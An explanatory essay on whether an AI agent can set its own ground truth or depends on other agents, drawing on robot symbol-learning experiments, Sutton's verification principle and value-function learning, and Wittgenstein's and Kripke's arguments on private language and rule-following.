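# Can an AI agent set its own ground truth, or does truth depend on other agents?

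## What the dispute is about

In machine learning, ground truth is whatever people or programs ultimately check a system's outputs against. For decades it mostly meant answers that humans had written down beforehand, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. Some AI researchers take the individual view, and think an agent can do without such answers by forming its own concepts, acting on them, and learning from the results whether the concepts were any good. According to the social view, which comes mainly from twentieth-century philosophy of language, nothing counts as correct or true for an agent until it and other agents share a practice of correcting one another.

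### A robot that sorts things by what they do

*Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (Kilic, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete example of the question, using a simulated robot arm at a table with a ball, a cube and a long block in three orientations. The arm either pushes an object 20 centimetres in a random direction or picks it up and drops it 20 centimetres away. It makes a thousand of these moves with each object. A camera takes a depth image before each move, and sensors record where the object goes, the force at the wrist and the contact inside the gripper during the move.

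A neural network then learns to predict that record from the image and the arm's movement. It must first compress the image into three binary digits and the movement into five, so it can tell apart at most eight kinds of object and 32 kinds of action. Training favours the differences between objects that help with prediction. The robot is never given words such as "ball" and "cube", which are the researchers' names for what it stores as short strings of ones and zeros.

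The researchers then gave the robot objects it had never handled, including a ring. The network put the ring in the ball's category based on the depth image alone. After three random trials, the system compared the ring's behavior with the predictions for each category and put it in the cube's category, because a ring lying on a table does not roll freely when pushed. For the ring and a T-shaped block, which also changed category, the robot stacked more successfully with the categories from trials than with those from the depth image.

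The robot has a concept if, as *To Cognize is to Categorize* (Harnad, 2005) maintains, categories are ways of behaving differently toward different kinds of things. Its predictions can be wrong. They missed the objects' recorded positions by an average of 1.70 centimetres, and nothing the robot computes about its own accuracy will reduce that error.

It is less clear that the category can be wrong. One observer may say that the system mistook the ring for a ball and then corrected itself. Another may say that it sorted first by shape and then by behaviour, and that neither sorting was a mistake. The first observer can reasonably reply that the categories are there to predict, and that the ball's category predicted the ring's motion badly. But the researchers made prediction error the thing to reduce, and they also supplied the push, the grasp, the sensors and the number of digits.

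### Agents, actions and rewards

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines an agent as an entity that senses and acts continuously in an environment, so that its outputs influence its later inputs. An agent does not need a body, so a program that browses the web and runs code qualifies.

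At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The full sequence of these over the agent's life is its experience stream. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

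A reward scores only the action the agent took, so the agent has to find out whether another would have been better, whereas in supervised learning each example comes with the right answer. Kilic and colleagues' network had no reward and learned to predict while the arm moved at random. The stream can therefore provide either a next observation to compare with the agent's prediction or a reward for its action. In both cases, something outside the stream has determined what matters, usually a designer for a machine and largely evolution for an animal.

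### Three things people call ground truth

The essay *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* uses the example of someone learning which mushrooms are edible. The learner samples mushrooms, labels them and gets feedback on whether each label was right. That feedback could be based on three different things, and researchers call all of them "ground truth".

- **Human reference labels.** A field guide lists the mushroom as edible. This is the everyday sense in machine learning. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) contrasts pattern recognition, where people provide truth labels, with a robot's forming of its own categories, where nobody does.
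- **Outcomes in the experience stream.** The learner eats the mushroom and is sick, or is not. Kilic and colleagues use the phrase in this sense when they compare predicted positions with "ground truth" positions.
- **Facts about the world.** The mushroom contains a toxin or it does not, whatever the guide lists and however the learner feels tonight.

A guide can be wrong about whether a mushroom is edible because of a misprint, and a learner's own experience can be wrong too. If the mushroom contains a toxin that harms the liver over ten years, it will seem harmless after each meal, and a learner who relies on outcomes will go on calling it edible.

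All three differ in a single experiment with an earlier robot from the same line of research. In *DeepSym*, Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues (2020) had a simulated arm poke objects from the front, the side and above, and trained a network to predict the results through a bottleneck of two binary digits. The network put cubes and upright cylinders in the same category 99.9 per cent of the time. This is an error if judged by human labels for shape, but not if judged by outcomes, because the two shapes respond alike to every poke the robot can make. The network also ignored size, because no outcome depended on it until the researchers added a new action, stacking one object on another. It then began to separate large cups from small ones, since an object dropped over a large enough cup falls in.

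### Three questions, and two kinds of claim

Whether an agent can set its own ground truth is at least three questions. The first is about origin, or where an agent's concepts come from. The second is about correctness, or what distinguishes an agent that uses a concept correctly from one that only thinks it does. Philosophers ask this about rules in general, and it is the harder half of the puzzle about the ring. The third is about truth, or what it means for a statement to be true.

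Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a woman who grows up alone on an island might learn by trial and error to avoid red mushrooms. A philosopher could take the individual view of origin and grant that she acquired the category on her own. The same philosopher could consistently take a social view of truth and hold that her avoidance of red mushrooms is neither true nor false. On this view, only statements can be true or false, and "red mushrooms are poisonous" is a statement only within a shared language in which people can challenge one another.

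Part of the philosopher's argument has unexpected support from Harnad (2024). In *Language Writ Large*, he argues that a word such as "cat" has a referent but no truth value, while the statement "That is a cat" has a truth value. He also thinks that learners can pick up categories directly from the consequences of their actions, and he does not conclude that truth is social. To reach that conclusion, the philosopher needs the further premise that statements require a shared language, and an opponent would attack that premise.

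The reverse combination is probably closer to common sense. A child learns the word "poisonous" from her parents, and could hardly have learned it otherwise, but whether a given mushroom is poisonous depends on its chemistry.

The child's case also shows that the social view is ambiguous. "Agents need other agents" may be a causal claim, that an agent cannot acquire something without others, or a constitutive claim, that the thing consists in relations to others. Most people learn to swim from someone else, but swimming does not consist in a relation to a teacher, whereas being married is a relation to another person and cannot be achieved through solitary learning.

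The two claims require different evidence. If a machine formed a concept without a teacher, that would be evidence against the causal claim about that concept. It would not refute the constitutive claim, because a defender can deny that the machine has a concept, or that anything makes the machine's use of it correct. Conversely, proof that every human child learns concepts from adults would not show that concepts consist in anything between child and adult.

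### The symbol grounding problem

Both sides claim to have solved a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in the 1980s and set out in full in 1990. The problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) put it in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, is how an AI system's internal representations and outputs can mean something independently of how outside agents such as humans interpret them.

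*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) discusses symbol systems, which manipulate tokens by rules that refer only to the tokens' shapes, as a computer program does. People can then interpret the result as being about horses or chess. Harnad compares such a system to a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might, with great effort, decipher it as a codebreaker would, but someone with no first language would keep going from one meaningless string to another. Harnad calls the meaning that readers find in such a system "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

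His proposed solution starts from the senses. An agent stores copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, which lets it judge whether two things look alike. From these copies it learns to extract the features that reliably distinguish a category from others it might be confused with, and it names the category. It can then combine names. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra at first sight if they have learned that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

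Harnad insists that names must be combined, because names that only sort things are "an inert taxonomy" and do not yet mean anything. By that test, grouping the ring with the cubes achieves little. Ahmetoglu and colleagues' robot gets somewhat further, because a second program turns its categories into rules, which combine several categories and can fail when tested. One rule is roughly that a ball released over a cup no larger than itself will rest on top, with probability 0.959.

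The solution leaves open where the learner's feedback comes from, and each side answers that differently. In 1990 Harnad suggested that a neural network could find the right features if it received sensory patterns "paired with feedback indicating their names", which requires somebody who already knows the names. In his broader 2024 account, the learner tries to do the right thing with objects, "whether eating them or naming them", and is guided by the consequences. Eating the wrong mushroom has consequences even for a solitary agent, but using the wrong name has consequences only if someone else is listening.

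On the individual side, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed that a robot's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that correlate with its own actions, with nothing built in and nothing supplied by a creature that already has meanings. Steels (2008) takes the social side in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, objecting that when people train a robot on labelled examples, the meanings still come from the people. In his experiments, pairs of robots invent words for colours, and a round succeeds if the hearer points to the sample the speaker chose. No human supplies the words or categories, so the meanings depend on the group of robots rather than on an outside interpreter. Steels also reports that robots can learn to tell colours apart without talking, though their categories then vary more from one robot to the next.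 This seems to support the individual view of how meanings originate, while suggesting that robots need communication to agree on them.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that meaning requires a difference between right and wrong use, and that neither proposal explains it. Taddeo and Floridi's robot has no goals, so nothing it does can count as success, and it is hard to see how it differs from a sunflower turning to the light. Steels's robots do succeed, but Müller asks "'success' to whom?", since the programmers decided what success would be. Goals alone would not be enough either, because plants have goals in this thin sense and mean nothing by them. If Müller is right, a theory that explains only how symbols connect to objects does not explain what makes their use correct, and this problem also applies to the robot with the ring.

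*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of grounding. Perceptual grounding comes from sensing and moving, causal-informational grounding from reliable channels that carry information from the world, and normative-social grounding from taking part in a community's practice of giving reasons. An individualist has to show that the first two can yield a standard of correctness by themselves, which those who hold the social view deny.

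### The two positions at full strength

According to the individual view, an agent that predicts and acts can seem right without being right even when no other agent is present, because believing a prediction does not make it come true. The best-known proponent of this view in AI is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that knowledge consists of statements about the stream of experience that the agent can test against that stream. David Silver, who has written with Sutton on learning from experience, also holds this view. Harnad holds it about the origin of basic categories, though not obviously about anything more.

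Defenders of the social view reply that a result alone does not settle which of the agent's commitments it counts against, and that an agent that alone decides what its categories were meant to cover can always redraw them to fit the result. They conclude that a real difference between being right and seeming right requires someone else who can hold the agent to what it meant. The main sources are Ludwig Wittgenstein, as Saul Kripke read him on following rules, and Donald Davidson, who argued that the idea of an objective world requires two creatures responding to each other and to the same thing. Steels holds a milder version, in which groups make categories and words line up.

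## The case that experience alone supplies ground truth

Sutton developed the core of his position in November 2001, in two short notes on why AI systems that people had filled with knowledge were so brittle. The best known of these systems was Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down common knowledge in an enormous database. Such a database might contain "Birds have wings", but it had no way to check whether they do, so people had to find and correct its mistakes. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, concluded that a system can build up and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He called this the Verification Principle, and argued that a system that violated it could never hold more knowledge than people were able to monitor.

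A system can meet the principle at one level and fail it at another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, checked its moves by searching through the positions they led to. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it used a human-tuned formula to score the positions where it stopped, and it never assessed that formula. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring.

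In the other note, written a day earlier, Sutton (2001) asked what a chair is. If a robot defines a chair as whatever sets off its visual chair detector, people still have to say which detections were mistakes. Robots that recognised doorways had the same defect, because when they failed to get through something they had classed as a doorway, they did not use the failure to improve their recognition. Sutton proposed giving the robot routines for trying to sit and a measure of whether it had succeeded, so that it could test and improve a recogniser of "sittable things" on its own.

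Strictly speaking, the robot's concept would be of things to sit on, not chairs, so it would include a low wall and exclude a doll's chair. Sutton accepted this because he wanted an AI to maintain its own representations even if they differed from everyone else's. He also admitted that checking takes a lot of work. It is easy to write that there is a book on the table, but very hard to specify even a few of the sights and touches involved in picking it up.

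### Knowledge as prediction

To check what it knows, a machine needs its knowledge in a form that events can contradict. Sutton's proposal is to express all of it as predictions about the experience stream: which events will follow which, and what will happen if the agent acts in a certain way. The main tool is the general value function, which Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, set out as a way to represent any knowledge a robot might have. In a common simplified form it is

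v(s) = E[C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + …]

Here s is the agent's present situation, and C₁, C₂, C₃ are the values of some signal at the next step, the one after that, and so on. Each γ discounts everything after it, as in the earlier sum of rewards, but γ can now differ from step to step. E is the average over everything that might happen if the agent followed a particular policy. The signal can be a reward or any other reading, such as a bump sensor or a battery voltage. Setting γ to 0 at some event ends the prediction there. Sutton and colleagues mention a racer's spouse, who may care less about when the race ends than about when the racer comes home for dinner.

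The agent does not know v and has to learn an estimate of it. Suppose a robot estimates the chance that its bumper will touch something at the next step. The signal is 1 for a touch and 0 for none, and γ is 0 because only one step matters. The robot predicts 0.6 and touches nothing. The learning rule moves the prediction part of the way towards the outcome, and the step size, here 0.1, sets how far:

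new prediction = 0.6 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.54

The robot can correct its prediction of 0.6 without anyone telling it that the number is too high. If it is often in the same situation and touches something a quarter of the time, its prediction will drift towards 0.25 and stay near it, wherever it started.

An agent can update a longer-range prediction before the whole outcome is known. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, it takes the next reading and adds its own next prediction, discounted by γ, as a stand-in for the rest. Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot again touches nothing, and its prediction from the new position is 0.5. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the old prediction moves from 0.6 to 0.585. Part of this target is the agent's own prediction, so the external check comes only from the reading at each step. Later readings affect earlier predictions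 only by changing the predictions in between.

Predictions can also build on each other, which is how Sutton expects concepts to form. One part of the system might learn "near an obstacle" as the probability of a high bump reading within a few seconds of moving at random. Another part could then use that prediction to learn to predict whether following a wall to its end would leave the robot near an obstacle.

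Sutton and colleagues define the accuracy of such knowledge as the closeness of the learned numbers to the true value function, which they call its "ground truth". They admit that they can rarely measure the error exactly. The true function is an average over everything that might happen under a policy the robot may hardly ever follow, so it never appears in the stream. It is a fact about the world, and the outcomes in the stream are evidence for it. This gives Sutton a standard that the agent cannot change by changing its mind, but it also means that the agent discovers its ground truth rather than setting it.

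### Why Sutton finds no ground truth in language models

Large language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. In 2025 Sutton told Patel that this gives them no prior knowledge to build on. He argued that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, so it can exist only if something would make that belief right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and the right prediction is the one that comes true. But he said language models have "no ground truth", because nothing defines which sentence a model should have produced.

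Patel objected that a language model does predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts when the real one differs from its prediction. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, because it is what the model should say, and that a prediction about the world would be about what happens in response. Patel pointed out that one can ask a model what a user will say next. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said the model would not change if the user then said something else.

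Patel is right that there is a ground truth here, in the ordinary sense of the term. Training compares each of the model's guesses with the word that somebody wrote. But that comparison cannot show whether what they wrote was true. If every field guide repeated the same misprint about a mushroom, a model would score well by repeating it too. Sutton's claim holds if he means that imitation includes no check against outcomes, but the claim he made is broader.

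He has since stated his objection more precisely. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He argued that systems that only generate cannot evaluate their output, so they cannot identify anything new and good they produce. He accepted that systems with an external check are capable of "true creativity and true discovery", and his examples included Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose code either passes its tests or does not. His objection therefore applies to language models without an external check, and many of the systems people now build on language models have one.

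### Rewards from consequences

An agent playing a game gets its score from the rules, but the right source is less obvious when the agent gives health advice or plans experiments. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts two sources. In human prejudgement, an expert rates the advice before anyone has followed it. A grounded reward comes from what happens afterwards, such as changes in the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

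They argue that under prejudgement an agent can learn only strategies that the rater appreciates. They also argue from history. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, but an agent that only imitated them would have kept reasoning the same way.

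Silver and Sutton allow people to supply rewards, provided the rewards are grounded in the consequences of an action. A user's report that a cake was tasty is grounded because the user ate what the recipe produced, whereas an expert's rating of the unbaked recipe is not. Silver and Sutton remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that interaction with people is part of that experience. This is consistent with the individual view, because the dog treats its owner as one more thing in the world to predict.

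Silver and Sutton also propose letting the user shape the reward. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn this into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user was unhappy with the results, the network would change how it calculates the score. The agent would optimise the measurements at the lower level and the user's satisfaction at the upper one. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback will direct a lot of autonomous learning. They say this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, which is also true when people set goals for each other.

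This second role, changing the reward, is harder to fit into the individual view. A user who reports on a cake supplies an outcome, but one who changes the reward tells the agent, in effect, that it was pursuing the wrong thing, even if all its predictions were accurate. That resembles the correction by others that is indispensable according to the social view. But it does not show that correctness consists in such correction, because Silver and Sutton are designing assistants, which have to do what somebody wants.

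### A world too big to label

Sutton now argues from the big world hypothesis that people cannot prepare all the right answers for an agent beforehand. He and his former student Khurram Javed explained the hypothesis in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. In his talk with Patel, Sutton gave the example of a new employee, who has to learn what their particular clients like.

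For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data, which developers generate by computer to supplement human text, "a big mistake". Javed argues that somebody must decide which synthetic data are good. To build a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data to generate. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, countered that self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers compare the simulator with real roads and fix it, so people still do the checking against reality. He would have the agent build its own simulator and correct it from its own experience.

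Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to try this. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton's opinion that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient". Deep learning methods tend to destroy old knowledge when they learn from one new example at a time. Part of Sutton's solution is to give every connection in the network its own step size (the 0.1 in the example above) and have the system learn the step sizes too, so that most connections barely change. In the podcast, he said his biggest ambition was a mind that keeps its own knowledge correct, the problem he posed in 2001. He also said he couldn't think of any system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this to systems that discover their own abstractions. So by their own account, no one has yet built the central part of the programme.

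Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is making a purer version of the same bet. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and had added six "cofounders" by September. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system that will learn without any human data, from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". That last phrase fits poorly with Sutton's view, which he gave to the same two people, that any simulation is microscopic beside the real world. Whoever builds a world for an agent also decides much of what the agent can find out there.

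### Who chose the signal?

Sutton's robot can tell whether it has sat only because somebody gave it a measure of sitting. When Patel asked what the reward would be for a general agent, Sutton answered that "the reward function is arbitrary". He said that it is winning for a chess player and may have to do with nuts for a squirrel, and that he would add a reward for understanding the environment better. Müller asks for whom it is a "success" when a robot meets its programmers' standards, and the same question applies to all of these rewards.

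General value functions allow a good reply because they separate the question from the answer. The designer may choose the signal, the policy and when the prediction ends, but once those choices define a question, neither the designer nor the agent decides whether the agent's answer is correct. For example, someone who wants to know how many more moves a game will last can set the signal to 1 for every move, and this does not determine how many moves there will be.

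The reply does not show whether the question was the right one. Suppose the sitting robot counts as seated when the pressure on its base passes some threshold. A cardboard box that holds briefly and then collapses will count as sittable, and the robot may predict perfectly whether the pressure will pass the threshold. To say the robot is wrong about which things are sittable, we have to appeal to the threshold's purpose, which so far only the designer knows.

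Sutton's plans for Oak would give the agent more of this work. In the summary of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, the agent constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself a task based on that feature, learns how to carry out the task and what doing so leads to, and uses the result to plan. The agent would then choose many of its own questions. Presumably it would still judge them by how much they helped with the main reward, which would still come from outside the agent.

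An individualist can reply that animals' reward signals also originate outside them. Evolution determined what squirrels find rewarding, without intending anything, and a squirrel can still be wrong about where its nuts are. If so, a signal's outside origin does not by itself prevent experience from supplying ground truth. A defender of the social view will ask what makes the squirrel's mistake a mistake about nuts, since all that happened is that it dug and got nothing.

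### Accurate predictions that are not knowledge

Researchers in Sutton's field have questioned whether accuracy is enough. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) used recordings from a robotic arm operated by a person to train two predictions of its elbow angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. Both used the same signal and learning settings, and differed only in how they encoded the arm's state. The first prediction rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The second followed the angle as it changed, so it didn't anticipate the changes. Yet the second had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

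Kearney and Pilarski conclude that a prediction can be accurate for poor reasons, and that reliability does not make it knowledge. They take this point from the philosopher Robert Brandom, and they do not deny that accuracy is related to truth. Sutton's defenders could answer that the stream contains the evidence to tell the two cases apart, since it shows whether a prediction moves before the signal does. That is correct, but the researchers, not the agent, saw this in a graph and knew it mattered. An agent that judged predictions by error alone would have kept the wrong one. The demonstration used only one signal from one arm, and it leaves open whether a better measure of error would have been enough.

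Kearney and Pilarski have a second argument that I think goes deeper, in that no better measure would answer it.

A prediction that is accurate in one set of situations may fail in another, and nothing in the world determines which set counts. Sutton and colleagues' definition doesn't settle this either, since it averages the error over "some distribution" of situations without specifying which. The big world hypothesis suggests that the situations that count are those the agent actually meets. But then the slow toxin is a problem again, because a learner who never connects the mushroom with the illness ten years later will have been accurate about everything it met.

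Errors can also go unnoticed when predictions are built on other predictions. Kearney (2020), in *What's a Good Prediction?*, describes a system that uses a prediction about bumping to construct a prediction of touch, then uses that prediction's output as the target for "touch-left" and "touch-right". These last two predictions could match the touch prediction perfectly even if it was wrong. Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, add that single predictions lack generality and so have no meaning by themselves, much as Harnad thought that names which only sort things have no meaning. They suggest that an agent could supply the generality by combining its predictions into a model of its environment, as Sutton also wants it to do.

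### Sellars and the given

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a more general difficulty in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Many philosophers had hoped to rest all knowledge on what the senses give us before we do any thinking. Sellars called this the myth of the given. A bare sensation is not a claim, so it cannot be a reason to believe anything. "This tie is green" is a claim and can support other beliefs, but a person can know it only by knowing other things too, such as what kind of light shows a tie's true colour. So anything that can support other knowledge also depends on other knowledge.

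In the *Horde* experiments, computer servers in the next room could affect the robot's magnetometer, and daylight, lamps and the shadows of passing people affected its light sensors. A high magnetometer reading alone doesn't show whether the cause is a magnet, a busy server or a fault.

Sutton can avoid part of this problem, because his robot can learn from a reading without interpreting it, just by comparing the number it predicted with the number it received. But the robot then knows only about readings. To know anything about servers, it needs many related predictions, so that an odd reading from one sensor counts against that sensor when the others read normally. Sellars would have accepted this, since he held that empirical knowledge is rational because it is a self-correcting process in which any claim can be questioned, though not all at once.

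Sellars would have objected at another point, because he held that to know something is to be able to justify it, and that people learn to give reasons as they learn a language. A reading caused the robot to go from 0.6 to 0.54, but the robot cannot offer the reading as its reason. This view of reasons is a further claim, which the attack on the given does not establish. One can agree with Sellars that no sensation justifies a belief on its own and still think that a solitary agent's predictions could justify one another.

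### Imitation as a place to start

Patel's main argument against Sutton was practical. An agent that never succeeds has no rewards to learn from. Imitating people gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and can then improve through experience. Sutton answered with his argument about ground truth, that without a right thing to say, prior knowledge has nothing to be about.

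That answer fails once somebody adds a reward. What a model learned from human text may not have been a belief about what would succeed, but it becomes a first guess about that when there is a test of success. Silver and Sutton's own essay gives AlphaProof as an example. The program began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, which checked whether each new proof was correct.

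Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely take so many steps that no one could reason them all out, so a young hunter has to copy the elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". It is surely more than that for the hunter, who could in principle learn from experience which ways of preparing the meat are poisonous, but might die doing so. The example strongly supports the social view as a causal claim about how people come to know such things, but whether the meat is safe does not depend on anyone teaching it.

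By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that in practice people who were fond of human knowledge had tended to neglect learning. Javed said developers could train on as much human data as they liked, provided the system kept learning afterwards. He did not think they could simply add continual learning to an existing model, because the new methods have to learn how to learn from the beginning.

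## Wittgenstein and Kripke on whether one agent can follow a rule

An agent that has a concept must be able to use it again in the same way. If the agent applies "edible" to one sort of mushroom on Monday and another on Tuesday, and nothing makes either use a mistake, it can't apply what it learned from Monday's meal to Tuesday's. Two arguments cast doubt on whether a solitary agent can have a standard for using a concept in the same way. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave one in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke drew the other from that book (1982). Defenders of the social view often treat them as one argument, but they have different premises and face different objections.

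### The diary

In section 258, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes the sign "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. The sign belongs to a language that is private in a strict sense. The words of such a language refer to what only the speaker can know, so nobody else can understand it. A diary in secret code is not private in this sense, because somebody could break the code. The everyday word "pain" is not private either, because people in pain wince and cry out, and others can learn the word from that.

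The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. "S" has a meaning only if using it correctly differs from merely seeming to oneself to use it correctly.
2. The diarist cannot define "S" in words that others understand, and can only attend to the sensation while writing the sign.
3. This gives "S" a meaning only if it settles what will count as the same sensation later.
4. Nothing settles that except the diarist's later impression that the sensation is the same.
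5. So whatever seems correct to the diarist is correct, and the difference that "S" needs does not exist.

Wittgenstein concludes that "S" means nothing, even to the diarist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the fourth step questions whether the diarist ever gave "S" a meaning. Suppose the diarist writes "S" a second time. If "S" means whatever sensation the diarist is having now, the entry cannot be false, so it reports nothing. If "S" means the sensation the diarist named before, there must have been a definite act of naming to remember, and that is what is in dispute. Wittgenstein compares the diarist to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true. Many readers took the step to be about bad memory, and objected that memory also fails people who speak English. But even a perfect memory would not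 help if the diarist had never given "S" a meaning.

Wittgenstein then supposes the diarist notices that whenever "S" seems the right thing to write, a manometer shows a rise in blood pressure. The diarist can now report a rise without looking at the manometer, and the manometer can show that the report is wrong. "S" now has a use and a standard of correctness, but only through its link with blood pressure, so it no longer belongs to a private language. Whether the sensation is "really" the same each time no longer matters, and "S" might as well mean "my blood pressure is rising".

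An agent that learns by acting is usually like Wittgenstein's diarist with a manometer. Sutton's robot predicts a touch with a number stored inside the machine, but an engineer can read that number, so it is not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Like the manometer, the robot's bumper can show that a prediction was wrong, however the robot then classifies its situation. A program that only grouped its inputs and predicted nothing would be closer to the diarist without a manometer, because nothing could show that a grouping was wrong.

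Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, thinks that even Wittgenstein's diarist can distinguish what seems right from what is right. In Wittgenstein's example, the diarist writes down "S" and, as far as we know, forgets it, so the sign has no consequences. Blackburn imagines a diarist who uses "S" to predict other sensations, or to get more of the pleasant ones. A reinforcement learning agent does something close to this with its rewards. Blackburn's diarist would find it absurd to think that whatever seems right is right, because "system soon enforces recognition of fallibility".

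Suppose a feeling T has always followed S, and one morning the diarist writes "S" but T does not come. The diarist would know that something had gone wrong, but could not easily tell whether they had misapplied "S" or trusted a regularity that does not hold. They could keep the regularity by deciding that the morning's sensation was not really S and that writing "S" was a mistake. Only a fact about what "S" covered before that morning could rule this out, and Kripke argues that there is no such fact.

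### Plus and quus

Kripke's argument, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, needs no private sensations. Suppose a woman has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind, and Kripke picked a low one to keep the example simple. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. Perhaps what she always meant by "plus" was a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

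x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer she has ever given fits both functions. Plus and quus both give 4 for 2 and 2, and 110 for 55 and 55. The sceptic accepts ordinary arithmetic, in which 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her made her word stand for plus and not for quus.

She might answer that she learned a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. But she has also used the word "count" only a finite number of times, and never for a heap made by combining 68 marbles with 57. Perhaps she meant something by "count" that gives 5 for such heaps. The sceptic can also reinterpret any other words she uses to explain the method.

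Kripke's sceptic allows the speaker a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, infers that the problem is about whether any fact makes it true that she meant plus, rather than about what she can know. If someone who knew all the facts could not tell that she meant plus, then no fact makes it true. Kripke considers several candidates for such a fact, including a mental image, a special feeling of meaning plus and the greater simplicity of addition, and argues on the sceptic's behalf that each one fails (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). The same reasoning would apply to every word and to the present as well as the past, so that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke found this conclusion "insane and intolerable".

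Wittgenstein probably would not have recognised the argument. He wrote that any course of action can be made to accord with a rule, but in the next paragraph he blamed the paradox on a misunderstanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorsed neither the paradox nor the solution he worked out on Wittgenstein's behalf.

### Agreement as a licence

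Under that solution, there is still no fact that makes it true that the woman means plus. The solution instead explains when people may say that she does, and what they gain by saying it. Smith may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree often enough with the ones Smith is inclined to give, especially in easy cases, and if Jones's mistakes look like slips in adding rather than like answering 5 to 68 + 57. This is useful to know about a grocer, for example, when buying five apples.

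A person considered alone has nobody to agree with. She is inclined to say 125, and Kripke sees no circumstances in which anyone could say that she should have answered differently. So it makes sense to call answers correct or incorrect only where people can compare what they say.

The majority can still be wrong. Kripke describes when people may say that somebody means addition, but he doesn't claim that a sum is true because most people accept it. Blackburn uses an orchestra with no score to show how bad that claim would be. In such an orchestra, a player who hits C sharp while the others play C major is wrong simply because the others are playing something else. Judgements don't work that way, because if everyone else suddenly began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who went on saying 125 would still be right.

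### Crusoe on his island

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer had already attacked the social reading of Wittgenstein in 1954. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since infancy and invents words for the birds and plants on his island. Ayer thought this was possible, and that Crusoe could name his sensations too. He argued that all checking ends in somebody recognising something. A man who asks his neighbour whether this is the same bird still has to recognise the neighbour's words, so asking doesn't help if unaided recognition is worthless.

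Ayer is right that Crusoe can name a bird and later misapply the name, since the birds come and go whatever Crusoe thinks. The diary argument need not deny this. Ayer's point about recognition also works well against versions of the diary argument that rest on bad memory. It is weaker against the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia, where the problem is that there may have been no definite naming for Crusoe to recall.

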